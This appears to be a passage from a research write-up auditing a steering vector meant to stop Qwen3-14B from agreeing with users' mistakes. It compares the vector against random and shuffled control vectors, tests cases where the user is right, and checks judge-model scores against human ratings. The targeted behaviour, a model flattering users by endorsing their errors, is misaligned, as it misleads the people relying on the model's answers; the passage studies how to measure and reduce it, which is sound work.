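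They audited a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. It raised the score for the correct answer by 4.23. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

- Random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. None of them matched it.
- Random combinations of the eight directions in which the activations varied most had larger effects, but none matched the steering vector either.
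- The third kind came from the original examples, with the two members of each pair swapped at random. Four of these had a larger effect than the steering vector.

The four vectors that did better pointed in nearly the same direction as the steering vector, with cosines above 0.8. Randomly swapping the pairs is meant to remove the concept, but it often doesn't. If every pair differed along the same line, random swaps could only give the steering direction or its opposite. Here, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how similar the control vectors are to the vector being tested.

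Across the whole set of controls, vectors more similar to the steering vector also had more of its effect. Those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 had 73% of the effect, and those with about 0.9 had 97%. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the effect requires this exact direction. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

Raj also used random and shuffled vectors as controls, and their average effect was close to zero. The difference may be because Raj steered each behaviour both up and down. If any disturbance moves a score the same way, that change counts as a gain when steering in one direction and a loss when steering in the other, so the two cancel in the average.

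SteerCheck also tested the vector in cases that call for the opposite behaviour. It used pairs of prompts about 64 facts, with the user wrong in one prompt and right in the other. Across two models, each scored in two ways, the vector improved the answers in all four cases when the user was wrong, but made them worse in three when the user was right. The vector may simply have made the models more likely to disagree, which a study that tested only mistaken users would have reported as better factual accuracy.

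Judge models' scores also need checking against human ratings. Three people rated free-form answers from the same two models. By their ratings, steering raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but by less than 2 points in Qwen3-14B, which could be chance. A judge model also rated the answers, but its ratings matched the human ratings too poorly to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. *AxBench*, SteerScope and Raj's test of free writing all relied on other judge models.
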